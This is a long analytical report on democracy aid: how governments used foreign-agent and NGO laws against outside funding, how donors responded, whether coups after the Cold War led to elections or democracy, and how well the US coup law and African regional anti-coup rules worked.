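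Ukraine's score rose from about 40 to the high 50s. Yushchenko then quarrelled with his main ally, Yulia Tymoshenko, and in 2010 Yanukovych won the presidency in a vote that international observers judged fair. He had Tymoshenko jailed, and the score fell back to about 40 by 2013. Protesters forced him out in February 2014, after about 100 of them had died, and Russia seized Crimea. The score recovered to around 50 before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Under martial law, Ukraine did not hold the parliamentary and presidential elections due in 2023 and 2024, and its score fell again.

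The revolutions still achieved something despite these reversals. Belarus and Azerbaijan started with lower scores and never had such a period of freer politics. Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine each later changed governments through an election at least once, which Lukashenko has never allowed in Belarus. But removing a ruler did not produce courts or parties strong enough to restrain the next one, and neither could the donors' exit polls and vote counts.

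## How have governments used NGO and foreign-agent laws against outside support?

Governments that feared an electoral revolution at home often restricted foreign funding for local NGOs. A foreign-agent law labels, restricts or penalises groups that receive money from abroad, and many broader NGO laws have the same effect. According to *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels, 2025), sixty aid-receiving countries passed at least one law that significantly restricted NGOs between 2005 and 2019. The donors most committed to democracy aid then tended to cut it, roughly as those governments had wanted.

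### How the laws work

A small group that wants to monitor an election with a grant from a Swedish agency may first have to register, and an official can ask for another document or never reply. The group may then need the government's permission to accept the grant, or have to receive it through a state bank. Uzbekistan's funding rules blocked 80% of foreign grants to local groups. If the money arrives, the government may tax it or bar groups with foreign income from political work. It may also require the group to call itself a foreign agent in everything it publishes, and prosecute staff who refuse.

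| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Slow or vague registration | Azerbaijan's 2009 law set no deadline for the justice ministry to answer an application |
| Prior approval of grants | Since April 2025, foreign donors have needed the government's consent to make grants in Georgia |
| Cap on foreign money | Ethiopia's 2009 law kept groups with more than 10% foreign income out of human rights work |
| Tax | El Salvador's 2025 law takes 30% of foreign funds |
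| Label | Russia's 2012 law created a register of "foreign agents" |
| Criminal penalties | Russia's 2015 law threatens prison for people who keep working with banned foreign organisations |

Most governments that restrict NGOs rely on administrative requirements, which let officials obstruct a group by delaying its paperwork without having to defend a ban. Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, coded eleven types of restriction in 96 countries. By 2016, 61% of these countries had made registration burdensome and about half had special registration rules for foreign-funded groups. Only 15% had banned all political activity by NGOs, and 6% had banned all foreign funding. The sample over-represents restrictive countries, so these shares are too high for the world as a whole, but the preference for administrative restrictions is clear.

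### Russia

Russia's 2006 law required NGOs to tell the government in advance about every project they planned, as Carothers (2006) reports in *The Backlash Against Democracy Promotion*. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2012, seven months after the disputed election of December 2011 and the protests that followed. Groups that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity", which the law defined loosely, had to register as foreign agents, label their publications and submit to extra audits. In Russian, "foreign agent" suggests spying, and almost every group refused to register. In 2014 parliament let the justice ministry add groups to the register without their consent.

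Golos, an association that monitored elections across Russia, was the first group fined, in 2013. The case was based on prize money from a Norwegian human rights committee, which Golos said it had sent back.

Later Russian laws widened the restrictions. From 2015, prosecutors could ban a foreign organisation as "undesirable". Parliament extended the foreign-agent label to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals in 2019, and since December 2022 officials have needed to allege only foreign influence, not foreign funding, to apply it. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, reports that the authorities have used the "undesirable" label against exiled groups and dozens of antiwar activists abroad. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants, a leader of Golos, to five years in prison for working with an "undesirable" network of European election monitors, and Golos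 closed two months later.

### Ethiopia, Georgia and El Salvador

Ethiopia's government expelled three American democracy organisations before the 2005 election, and its prime minister, Meles Zenawi, said on television that there would be no "Rose Revolution" there. The opposition did unexpectedly well, and security forces killed nearly 200 people in the unrest that followed. A 2009 law barred groups from work touching on domestic politics if they received more than 10% of their funds from abroad. Of 125 local groups working on human rights and democracy, only 12 or 13 managed to register again.

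Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, and parliament lifted the 10% limit the following year. But the authorities suspended several leading human rights groups in late 2024, and Hivos' *New Approaches to Defending Global Civil Society* (2026) lists Ethiopia among eight countries whose governments tightened the rules for civil society in 2025. The others include Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Nepal and Zambia.

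Georgia's ruling party withdrew a foreign-agent bill in March 2023 after large protests, then passed a similar one in May 2024 despite even larger protests. The new law required NGOs and media outlets with more than 20% foreign funding to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Most refused. In April 2025 parliament added a second foreign-agent law, with prison terms of up to five years, and a rule requiring government approval for foreign grants. That August, prosecutors froze the bank accounts of seven NGOs, including the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, which had run the parallel vote count in 2003.

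El Salvador passed its foreign-agent law in May 2025, two days after police arrested Ruth López, the head of anti-corruption work at the human rights group Cristosal. The law imposed a 30% tax, created a register, and gave the government power to decide who was exempt. In July, Cristosal moved its staff out of the country.

### Is every such law illegitimate?

Governments that pass these laws often cite the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, and Georgia's rulers presented their 2025 law as a translation of it. The American act targets people who act on a foreign principal's behalf, for example by lobbying on its instructions. Russia's 2012 law treated foreign money as sufficient proof of such a relationship, so a group that chose its own projects became an agent by accepting a grant.

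Democracies have a reasonable interest in who pays for their politics. Many have adopted variants of these rules, as Robinson (2024) notes in *The Regulation of Foreign Funding of Nonprofits in a Democracy*. Robinson finds that protecting a country's self-government may be the strongest argument both for and against limits on foreign funding. Voters may want to know that a campaign depends on foreign money, but they also need groups that can criticise the government. A disclosure rule could serve both purposes if it applied equally to the government's friends and critics, but the laws in Russia and Georgia don't.

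### Why did the laws spread?

Carothers, writing just after Russia passed its 2006 law, saw the "color revolutions" as a clear trigger for new restrictions. Politicians from China to Zimbabwe cited the revolutions to justify them. He also blamed President George W. Bush for making democracy promotion central to his foreign policy, which helped autocrats present their resistance as opposition to American interventionism.

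The timing supports part of this account. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan tightened control over foreign-funded groups in 2005, soon after protesters overthrew the government in neighbouring Kyrgyzstan. But in Glasius and colleagues' data, restrictions rose steadily from 1997, three years before Milošević fell, so the revolutions may have sped up the trend but can't have started it.

A second explanation is that governments act when they feel threatened at home. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash 2016) covers 153 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2012, 39 of which adopted laws restricting foreign money for NGOs. Countries that received more aid were more likely to adopt such laws, especially after competitive elections. *Defunding Dissent* (Christensen and Weinstein 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from data on nearly 100 countries, and adds that fear of international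 retaliation can deter governments.

Dupuy and colleagues found only a small effect, though. Multiplying aid by about 2.7 (one log unit) raised the probability of a new law by 6.7%. Based on their totals, about 1.5% of countries without such a law adopted one in an average year. If the 6.7% is a proportional increase, as seems likely, nearly tripling aid would raise that yearly chance only to about 1.6%. The link may be stronger than it looks, because total aid may be a poor measure of the money that reaches a government's critics.

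Glasius and colleagues tested whether governments restrict NGOs in response to protest in their region or by copying their neighbours' laws. Large demonstrations elsewhere in the region made no detectable difference the following year, but neighbours' laws did. If the other countries in a region had one more restriction on average, a country's own expected number of restrictions was about twice as high.

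Neither result is conclusive. The protest measure is the size of each country's largest demonstration, so a huge march that changed nothing counts for more than a small crowd that brought down a president, even though the small crowd would frighten other rulers more. The result on copying could partly reflect existing similarities between neighbours, such as their regimes and legal traditions, because the model adjusted for differences between years but not for lasting differences between regions.

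The text of the laws is better evidence of copying. Glasius and colleagues read 26 restrictive laws from Africa and the Middle East and found that 20 of them, from 15 countries, had provisions closely resembling those in other countries' laws, sometimes almost word for word. One Egyptian provision reappeared in Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan.

Copying between countries explains the wording of these laws, and perhaps their timing, better than it explains the motive, because a government that sees no threat has little reason to copy its neighbour's law. Most plausibly, rulers restrict NGOs when critics worry them, and each new law in the region makes the next one easier to draft and less embarrassing to pass.

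### How donors responded

Right and colleagues assembled records of more than two million aid projects and calculated how much each of 19 donors committed to each of 110 countries every year from 2005 to 2019. They compared each donor's democracy aid to a country before and after the country's first restrictive law in that period, adjusting for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

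Averaged over all donors, democracy aid did not clearly change. The study's headline 70% fall applies to "democracy-oriented" donors, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers donors in the top quarter by the share of their worldwide aid that went to democracy over the previous three years. Sweden, at nearly 25%, ranks highest among the large donors, and France, at under 2%, ranks near the bottom. The second covers donors in the top quarter within the country around the time of the law. Before a law, such a donor committed an average of $4.7 million a year to democracy projects in the country, so a 70% cut comes to about $3.3 million a year.

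The second definition can overstate the cut, because a donor whose democracy spending in a country was unusually high just before the law would probably have spent less afterwards anyway. The first definition largely avoids this problem and gave a similar result. A comparison with synthetic controls built from countries without such a law showed a cut of 57% in the first year and 84% by the fifth. The estimate barely changed after controlling for other signs of democratic decline, such as attacks on journalists, so the laws themselves probably contributed to the cut.

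The size of the cut is less certain because of how the researchers handled years without aid. They added 1 to every amount and took the logarithm, which gives a fall to zero a lot of weight. For example, if ten donors each gave a country $1 million a year, and after the law one stopped completely while the others changed nothing, total aid would fall by 10%. But with amounts in single dollars, the average logarithm would fall by about 1.4, which the usual conversion turns into a 75% cut.

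This may have happened in the real data. Of 271 pairs of a democracy-oriented donor and a recipient, 31 had no aid for the whole five years after the law, and in about as many, aid stopped at first and later resumed. When the researchers left out years with no aid, the fall was still statistically significant under the first definition but not under the second. However, leaving those years out ignores the donors who withdrew entirely. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that aid fell, but 70% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the money that disappeared.

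How donors respond to these laws depends heavily on the government. In Cambodia, after a 2015 law of average severity, all five democracy-oriented donors cut their democracy aid by at least half, and two ended it. In Ethiopia, where the law was far harsher, only two of five cut theirs. The Ethiopian government let donors negotiate exemptions for their own programmes and for international NGOs, so donors kept spending but dropped the local groups that continued to work on forbidden subjects.

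Researchers disagree about whether governments lose aid after passing these laws. Dupuy and Prakash (2018), in *Do donors reduce bilateral aid to countries with restrictive NGO laws?*, found that aid from individual donor governments fell by 32% after a country restricted NGOs' finances by law. Right and colleagues, using later data and more laws, found no change in total aid and no consistent change in economic aid. They also found that democracy aid fell for NGOs and other bodies outside the recipient's state, but held steady when channelled through the recipient government. If they are right, a ruler can cut his critics' funding without losing his own, and the fear of retaliation that Christensen and Weinstein describe has little basis.

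### What happened to the groups

*Death by Law* (Fransen and Dupuy, 2024) tested whether restrictions reduced the number of international NGOs in 96 countries between 1992 and 2018, and found no drop in the total. Restrictions on funding had no detectable effect even on human rights organisations, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that funding rules would matter most. Only restrictions on advocacy had a detectable effect, and only on human rights organisations. Each further step on the study's scale of advocacy restrictions was associated with about eight fewer of these organisations in a country.

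This is one significant result from a series of tests, and the counts come from a yearbook survey that only about 35% of organisations answer. A group that went underground would also disappear from the yearbook without having closed. But the result is consistent with what happened in individual countries. In Ethiopia, advocacy groups that survived the 2009 law generally switched to providing services. In India, the authorities used a 2010 law on foreign contributions to cancel thousands of organisations' licences, and Greenpeace was among the groups that had to close operations. Some groups elsewhere rebranded as consultants or social enterprises.

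So civil society usually stays about the same size but scrutinises the government less. A donor who counted active NGOs would miss the change. Researchers also code these laws by when governments adopt them, not when officials enforce them, so the averages mix laws that officials enforce regularly with laws that mainly frighten people.

### Did the assistance backfire?

Supporters of democracy aid sometimes argue that rulers wouldn't restrict it unless it worked. The argument has some merit. Governments have focused their restrictions on election monitors and human rights groups and mostly left alone groups that run clinics. Exposing election fraud was also the West's main contribution to Ukraine's 2004 revolution.

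A restriction on outside support shows what a ruler fears, or wants the public to fear, which is not good evidence of what the support achieved. Carothers thought that Russia and China, whose governments faced no serious challengers, were using the colour revolutions largely as an excuse for restrictions, while some weaker governments were genuinely afraid of aid that was much less powerful than they supposed. Western organisations encouraged the fear by claiming credit for events in which they had played a minor part. If a government loses little by passing such a law, it may do so to remove even a small nuisance.

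The opposite charge is that the aid harmed the people it was supposed to help. Foreign funding did leave local groups exposed. Ethiopia's government could close most of the country's human rights groups by capping foreign funding, because nearly all of them depended on it. But many of those groups would never have existed without that money, so it is hard to say that it left them worse off. In Russia, refusing foreign money would not have protected groups for long, because the authorities went on to label people who had received none as foreign agents. The stronger complaint is that donors encouraged groups to depend on them, then in many cases withdrew when the groups came under attack.

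### Would less visible support avoid the problem?

Donors have tried several quieter methods, with mixed results. The EU negotiated an agreement that let its money bypass Ethiopia's limit on foreign funding, which worked because the Ethiopian government was willing to bargain. In Cambodia, Sweden halved its democracy aid but kept funding twelve local human rights organisations through Diakonia, a Swedish NGO. Diakonia kept a low profile to protect its staff and registration, and encouraged its partners to do the same. Some of the more defiant partners resented this and called it fearful. Sweden ended all its bilateral aid to Cambodia in 2024.

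*Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* (2025) describes NGOs that also adapted on their own by finding new sources of money, setting up affiliates or turning to their communities for support. Local funding is the safest defense against the charge of foreign control, but it is scarce in poor countries, and businesses that depend on the state's goodwill rarely fund its critics.

Secret funding is riskier because the authorities, if they discover it, can present it as proof of the conspiracy they had alleged. The local recipients then face prison, while the donor's staff can go home. Keeping a donor's name off a project is defensible if the recipients understand and accept the danger, but it can't protect a group that has to work publicly, such as an election monitor, which must publish its findings to be useful.

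These laws may be easier to stop before they pass. In 2013, Kenyan NGOs helped defeat a bill that would have capped foreign funding at 15% of a group's income, partly by explaining which health and education services would close. Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a foreign-agent bill in 2016. But Kyrgyzstan adopted a similar law in 2024, the same year as Georgia, so such a victory may last only until the government feels strong enough to try again.

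## Why did coups after the Cold War lead to elections sooner?

After the Cold War, soldiers who seized power usually held an election within a few years, unlike most of their predecessors. Western threats to cut off aid probably explain part of the change. But far fewer of these coups led to democracy than to elections, and researchers disagree about whether coups make democracy more likely at all.

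### Counting elections after coups

*Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013) compared successful coups before and after 1991. Roughly a quarter of the earlier coups led to a competitive election within five years, compared with about 72% of the later ones. *Electoral Reversals*, their 2008 draft of the study, put the later share at 74%.

In the election data that Marinov compiled with Susan Hyde, a vote can count as "competitive" if the law allows opposition, more than one party can take part and the ballot offers a choice of candidates, even if the count is dishonest. Egypt's 2014 presidential election would probably qualify, although Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the previous year's coup, won about 97% of the vote against one opponent. By then the security forces had killed hundreds of supporters of the president he overthrew, and the government had banned their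 movement, the Muslim Brotherhood.

Marinov and Goemans also found that after the Cold War, the countries most dependent on Western aid held competitive elections soonest after coups, as we would expect if donors' threats worked. But dictators in the 1990s were calling multiparty elections even without a coup, as Moi did in Kenya, so juntas that held elections were partly following a wider trend. Aid-dependent countries may also have been more exposed to other kinds of outside pressure.

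In *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, Chacha and Powell (2016) examined more than 200 coups and found that countries with closer economic ties to the rest of the world were more likely to become democratic afterwards. Juntas may therefore have worried about losing trade and investment as well as grants.

### Why would a junta promise a vote?

*A coup for democracy* (Goemans 2014), a summary for general readers, starts its explanation with the Soviet collapse, which removed a major source of aid to poor countries. The EU, and later the United States, then promoted the rule that a new regime must quickly schedule and hold elections or lose aid. As with other conditions on aid, the threat was more credible once rulers could no longer turn to Moscow. Juntas also need money urgently, since unpaid soldiers may stage the next coup.

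Officers who hold an election risk prison as well as the loss of power, so they may want legal protection first. In February 2010, soldiers in Niger arrested President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved parliament and used a referendum to extend his rule. The junta's leader, General Salou Djibo, secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters, held elections, and handed power in 2011 to Mahamadou Issoufou, a former opposition leader. Donors who want a quick handover may have to tolerate such immunity, although it also makes the next coup less risky for its plotters.

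Goemans argues that the prospect of a compulsory election also discourages some coups. Suppose, in an invented example, that policies run from 0 to 100, the dictator is at 20 and the average voter wants 60. An officer at 30 wants to replace the dictator and rule for life. But if he has to hold an election, policy will move to about 60, which is further from his own view than the dictator's policy, so he is better off not staging a coup. An officer at 50 would still gain from one. There would be fewer coups, and a larger share of them would be led by officers willing to accept an election.

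Coups did become much rarer after 1992, as this theory predicts. But superpowers had also stopped sponsoring coups against each other's allies, and the model leaves out officers' desire for power and money. If Goemans is right, the rise from a quarter to 72% overstates how much pressure changes a given junta's behaviour, because the officers least willing to hold elections no longer seize power.

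### The American coup law

The United States wrote its version of the threat into law. The Congressional Research Service (2020) traces the law to a budget act for 1985, which barred aid to El Salvador if the army overthrew the elected president. Congress extended the rule to all countries the following year. The current version, Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid budget, bars direct aid to a government after a "duly elected" head of government is deposed in a military coup or a coup in which the military plays a decisive role. The statute doesn't define "duly elected".

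The rule therefore imposes no penalty for overthrowing a dictator. Once it applies, aid can't resume until the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office, according to *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*, an article on the national security law website Lawfare. Scheduling a vote isn't enough. But the law can't make the vote fair, and officials decide whether the winner counts as democratically elected.

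American officials also decide whether and when to apply the military-coup provision, since the law sets no deadline for finding that a coup has happened. In Honduras, for example, soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009 and flew him to Costa Rica. The Supreme Court had ordered his arrest and Congress voted to replace him, which gave American officials a reason to doubt that this was a purely military coup. In September the State Department ended more than $30 million of aid without formally finding that the provision applied. The interim government stayed in power until the presidential election already due that November, and the United States recognised the winner. Honduras had an elected president again, but the pressure had failed to restore Zelaya.

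In Egypt, the army removed Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, a year after he had won the presidency in a competitive election. The Obama administration decided that the law didn't oblige it to say whether this was a coup. It later withheld some weapons and $260 million in cash, but continued much of the aid and released the weapons in 2015. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, a study of foreign reactions to coups, reports that senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted a firm response, while leading members of the House feared that a firm response would make Egypt more authoritarian.

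A full cut in American military aid to Egypt might not have changed much. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states immediately offered the new rulers $12 billion, about nine times the yearly American amount (Oxford University Press, 2016). Egypt illustrates what Marinov and Goemans's theory implies when a junta has another patron. The generals still held an election, but they controlled it.

Congress has since made exceptions. A 2023 edition of the Congressional Research Service guide to the rule lists Egypt and Pakistan among the countries with exemptions. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government in 1999, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress let the US president lift the restriction because the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Musharraf held a referendum on his own rule in 2002 and claimed about 98% of the vote.

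In the 2023 budget, Congress let the administration waive the restriction on aid after coups for national security, to "improve consistency and transparency", according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can now admit that a coup has happened without losing aid they consider vital. But a junta that hosts an American base has more reason to expect a waiver. The United States had spent over $100 million on a base in Niger, and when the army took power there again in 2023, the administration avoided the word "coup" for more than two months. According to Lawfare, the restriction depends on what happened, whether or not officials use the word.

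Officials may have better reasons to hesitate before declaring a coup. In *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that declaring a coup too early can help an unstable attempt succeed, while waiting too long suggests acceptance. The law restricting aid after coups was still in force in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). However, there is less aid to cut since USAID closed.

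### Do coups lead to democracy?

Wright, Geddes and colleagues argue that coups against dictators more often produce another dictatorship than a democracy. They studied coups between 1950 and 2015 and counted a country as democratic only if power changed hands through a free and fair election. The table gives the share of coups that led to each outcome. It shows a range for democracy in the first period because they report 14% within two years of the coup, but their other two figures imply 12%.

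| After a successful coup against a dictatorship | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| New dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy | 12–14% | 40% |
| Same regime with a new leader | 32% | 10% |

Their figures also show that the share of coups leading to democracy roughly tripled after the Cold War, though a new dictatorship was still the most common result. These percentages are less certain than they look. In a separate analysis of state killings, the same researchers counted 19 successful coups against dictatorships from 1990 to 2014. Seven led to democracy, seven to a new dictatorship and five only to a change of leader. Seven out of 19 is 37%, but with so few cases the plausible range is about 20% to 60%.

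On a yearly index, repression rose after coups that installed new dictatorships and fell after coups that led to democracy. Guinea was one of the worst cases. Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power there in December 2008, a day after the longtime ruler died, and in September 2009 his security forces killed more than 150 protesters.

Guinea also shows why the two sets of researchers can report different findings from similar events. It held a competitive presidential election in 2010, within two years of the coup, so it would count as a success by Marinov and Goemans's standard, but Wright and colleagues' data include no transition to democracy there.

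The two studies also include different coups. Marinov and Goemans counted coups against democracies as well as dictatorships, and countries whose armies overthrow a democracy tend to return to elections quickly, which raises the 72% figure. Wright and colleagues left these cases out because a democracy that returns to elections two years after a coup has gained nothing. Including them makes sense for studying how juntas behave, but not for judging whether coups are good for democracy.

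### The argument over comparisons

Some of these dictatorships would have become democratic without a coup. In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, Thyne and Powell note that the vast majority of coups happen outside democracies. They compared dictatorships that had a coup in the same year or the previous two years with those that didn't, and found that democracy was more likely after a coup. They argue that even a failed attempt can push a ruler towards reform by showing him that he is losing the army's support.

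Wright and colleagues reran this analysis, and the effect disappeared once they accounted for whether the military was already in power. Military regimes have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to give way to democracy, so leaving out regime type attributes its effect to the coup. Even with Thyne and Powell's method, a coup after the Cold War was associated with only a 1.2% higher chance of democracy. About 6% of failed coups preceded a transition to democracy, and 3% preceded a new dictatorship.

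Both teams used the list of coups in Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, so their disagreement comes mainly from how they made comparisons. Wright and colleagues compared each dictatorship's years soon after a coup only with that same dictatorship's other years. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between regimes, such as whether generals run them. But a junta that hands over power within two or three years adds nothing to the estimate, because all of its years count as soon after a coup.

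Michael Miller objected in 2016 that this method effectively removes the juntas that hold elections quickly. He instead compared each country with itself over its whole period of dictatorship, so that Niger's junta of 2010–11 could be measured against the country's earlier years of authoritarian rule. In this comparison, coups after the Cold War were associated with a higher chance of democracy. Wright and colleagues replied that they had already reported this result in an appendix, and that his method does not account for differences between successive regimes in the same country.

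They also listed the 16 juntas that their preferred method had left out. Eight of these gave way to democracy, but four of the eight had themselves overthrown a democracy, so they aren't evidence that coups help. The other four were Haiti in 1988, Guinea-Bissau in 2003, Niger in 2010 and Egypt in 2011.

Miller has the better argument about method, because a test of whether juntas hand over power shouldn't exclude the ones that do so fastest. But four cases are too few for a confident estimate, and all four countries later had another coup. Haiti's army overthrew the new elected president within eight months, and Egypt's did the same after a year. Guinea-Bissau's coup came in 2012 and Niger's in 2023. Wright and colleagues' other finding, that coups raise the chance of a new dictatorship, holds with either method.

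A simpler comparison gives a similar impression. Predictive Heuristics' blog post *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) grouped countries into broad categories from autocracy to full democracy and checked each country's category two years after its coup. The most common result was no change in category, which was the case for 41% of the 227 successful coups.

An average may also hide differences between coups. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) recorded the rank of those who led coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups by senior officers succeeded more often but usually kept an authoritarian system in place under new leaders. Coups by junior and middle-ranking officers were more likely to bring down the regime and create an opening for democracy. This is plausible, since a general who has done well under a dictatorship has less reason to dismantle it. But an opening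 can also lead to a worse dictatorship, as in Guinea under Camara, who was a captain.

### Elections that keep coup leaders in power

Holding an election can help officers justify a coup. Grewal and Kureshi argue in *How to sell a coup* that a coup leader has to justify both his right to rule and the way he took power. If he removed a dictator, he can say he did it to make an election possible. That is harder to claim after removing an elected leader, because an election reminds people of the vote he overturned and may return the ousted party to power.

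Grewal and Kureshi tested this on military regimes from 1946 to 2014. Officers who had ousted elected leaders were less likely to hold elections than those who had ousted dictators, unless they depended on American military aid. This fits the coup law, which penalises coups only against elected leaders and ends the penalty once an elected government takes office. The evidence is indirect, though, because recipients of American military aid differ from other countries in many ways, and the law didn't exist for most of the period. The finding also seems to conflict with the fast return of elections in overthrown democracies. This may be because their data include many Cold War juntas, which faced little pressure to hold elections.

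Mauritania's coup leader satisfied foreign governments by holding an election and still kept power. General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz overthrew an elected president in August 2008. He agreed to an election after donors suspended aid and African governments imposed sanctions. He resigned from the army to stand in it, won with about 52% of the vote in July 2009, and then governed for ten years.

Zimbabwe's army forced out Robert Mugabe in November 2017, after 37 years in power. *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports that his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, soon promised "free and fair" elections within months. The constitution already required a vote in 2018, so he gave up little by promising one. He won narrowly after a campaign in which state media favoured him. Soldiers shot dead six people during protests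 over the delayed results. The election was competitive, but the same party stayed in control.

Some critics think outsiders' focus on elections contributes to later coups. Ernest Harsch's *African Coups and the Limits of Electoralism* (summarised in Columbia University's Institute of African Studies, *New Publication*, 2025) blames the coups of the early 2020s partly on political systems that offered citizens little beyond voting, and on elected leaders who were corrupt and restricted participation. Niger is a partial exception, since its 2011 elections led to twelve years of elected government, though that also ended in a coup.

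### Do hostile reactions bring juntas down sooner?

Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, tested whether criticism at home and abroad shortened the rule of leaders who came to power through coups. They expected it would, because rival officers and protesters can infer from condemnation that they may find support against the new ruler. Hostile foreign reactions were associated with shorter rule.

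The link may exaggerate the effect of condemnation because foreign governments may act more readily against rulers who already look weak, as they may with democratic sanctions. Sisi received money and visits in the months after his coup partly because few people expected him to fall. Isolating the effect would require a reaction unrelated to the junta's prospects, such as a policy that applied automatically to every coup.

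*Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* links foreign support to coup leaders who move towards elections, and condemnation to those who move towards authoritarian rule. Condemnation may backfire if an isolated junta decides that it has nothing to gain from leaving office and cracks down instead. But outsiders also tend to welcome officers who have removed a dictator and promised a vote, and to condemn those who have removed an elected president, so their reactions may reflect the junta's intentions rather than shape them.

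If both results are right, condemnation makes juntas fall sooner but the surviving ones more repressive. Donors could try to avoid this by offering recognition and money for a handover while keeping penalties in place until it happens. Even then, a short-lived junta may lose power to another one. In Burkina Faso, the officer who took power in January 2022 lasted eight months before a captain overthrew him.

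## Do regional anti-coup rules prevent or reverse coups?

Governments adopted regional anti-coup rules to make punishment automatic, so that officers would know the penalties for a coup beforehand. The African Union's rules may have discouraged some coups between 2000 and 2019, but they did not stop the wave that followed. They have also rarely made soldiers give power back.

We can only infer whether the rules deter coups from how often coups happen. To judge whether they help reverse coups, we can look at individual cases for signs that officers handed power back sooner or more fully than they would have otherwise.

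### The African Union's rules

The Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, mostly treated coups as internal matters, and many of the presidents at its summits had taken power by force. In July 2000 its members adopted the Lomé Declaration, which lists four kinds of unconstitutional change of government: a military coup against an elected government, the removal of such a government by mercenaries, its removal by rebels, and a president's refusal to leave after losing a free election. Members agreed to condemn any such change at once and bar the new rulers from the organisation's decision-making bodies. The rulers would then have up to six months to restore constitutional order before facing sanctions such as visa bans.

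The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, gave this policy legal force. Article 30 bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from taking part in the Union's activities. The Peace and Security Council, 15 states elected by the Union's members, decides when to apply it. The Council seeks consensus but can act by a two-thirds vote, and no state has a veto. It must first decide that an unconstitutional change has happened, and politics can influence that decision.

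The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007 and in force since 2012, added a fifth kind of unconstitutional change: amending a constitution in a way that infringes on the principles of democratic change of government. It also introduced a ban, in Article 25(4), on coup leaders standing in the elections that restore constitutional order. The ban would stop them from gaining recognition as Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz did in Mauritania, by winning the presidency in an election after his coup. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d'état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies*, call this recognition the most cherished prize of coup-making.

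### ECOWAS and the Americas

ECOWAS, the West African bloc, has stronger tools. Its 2001 protocol on democracy rejects taking or keeping power by unconstitutional means, and its leaders can close borders, freeze assets and ban travel as well as suspend a member. They have particular leverage over the countries that share the West African CFA franc, because a common central bank holds those governments' reserves. An earlier protocol also lets ECOWAS use force when someone overthrows an elected government or tries to. The bloc's standby force consists of troops that members pledge but keep at home, so it can act only if governments send them.

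The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in 2001. The charter allows two-thirds of the members to suspend a state after an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order". The South American trade bloc Mercosur adopted a similar clause after a crisis in Paraguay in April 1996, when General Lino Oviedo defied the president's order to give up command of the army. He backed down after Paraguay's neighbours, the OAS and the United States opposed him. *The Economist* wrote at the time that without Mercosur, Paraguay would almost certainly have returned to military rule. If so, Mercosur's members helped prevent military rule before the bloc had adopted its clause.

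After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the Organization of American States suspended the country, no government recognised the interim president, Roberto Micheletti, and sanctions may have cost as much as $2 billion in total, but none of this restored the ousted president to office.

### Did the rules make coups rarer?

Successful coups in Africa became less common after 2000. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 successful military coups between 1952 and 2012, with 63 before 1990, 10 after the Lomé Declaration of 2000, and so 15 in between. The rate fell from about 1.4 a year in the 1990s to 0.8 a year afterwards. Souaré attributes the decline to the African Union's policy, helped by regional bodies, international partners and other factors.

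The Institute for Security Studies' *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* gives similar figures for a longer period, with an average of 2.2 coups a year from 1960 to 1989, 1.6 in the 1990s and 0.8 from 2000 to 2019. The institute, an African think tank, attributes both falls to the policy of "zero tolerance" for coups. But the first fall came before the Lomé Declaration, so something else must have caused it, most likely the end of the Cold War and the spread of multiparty elections. The same cause may also have contributed to the second fall. If the rules caused all of the second fall, they prevented about 16 coups in twenty years, which is best read as an upper limit.

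Powell, Lasley and Schiel's *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016) tries to separate these influences statistically. It estimates that the risk of coups fell meaningfully once the African Union's rules were in place, and by more than it fell after the end of the Cold War. The estimate adjusts for the number of democracies nearby, so the decline doesn't simply reflect more democratic neighbourhoods. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US Defense Department institution, concludes in a summary with the same title that regional penalties explain the decline and may have deterred many more attempts.

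That conclusion is too strong because almost every African country came under the rules at the same time, leaving no comparison group within Africa. Any other change that affected the whole continent around 2000 would look like an effect of the rules, and there were several, including debt relief, faster economic growth and donors' greater readiness to cut aid after coups. Powell and his co-authors also found that the African Union was just as effective where they expected it to have little leverage, which they treat as good news for the Union. But if penalties were what deterred officers, they should have deterred them most in the countries with the most to lose. The equal effect suggests either that officers cared more about legitimacy than money or that something other than the rules was at work.

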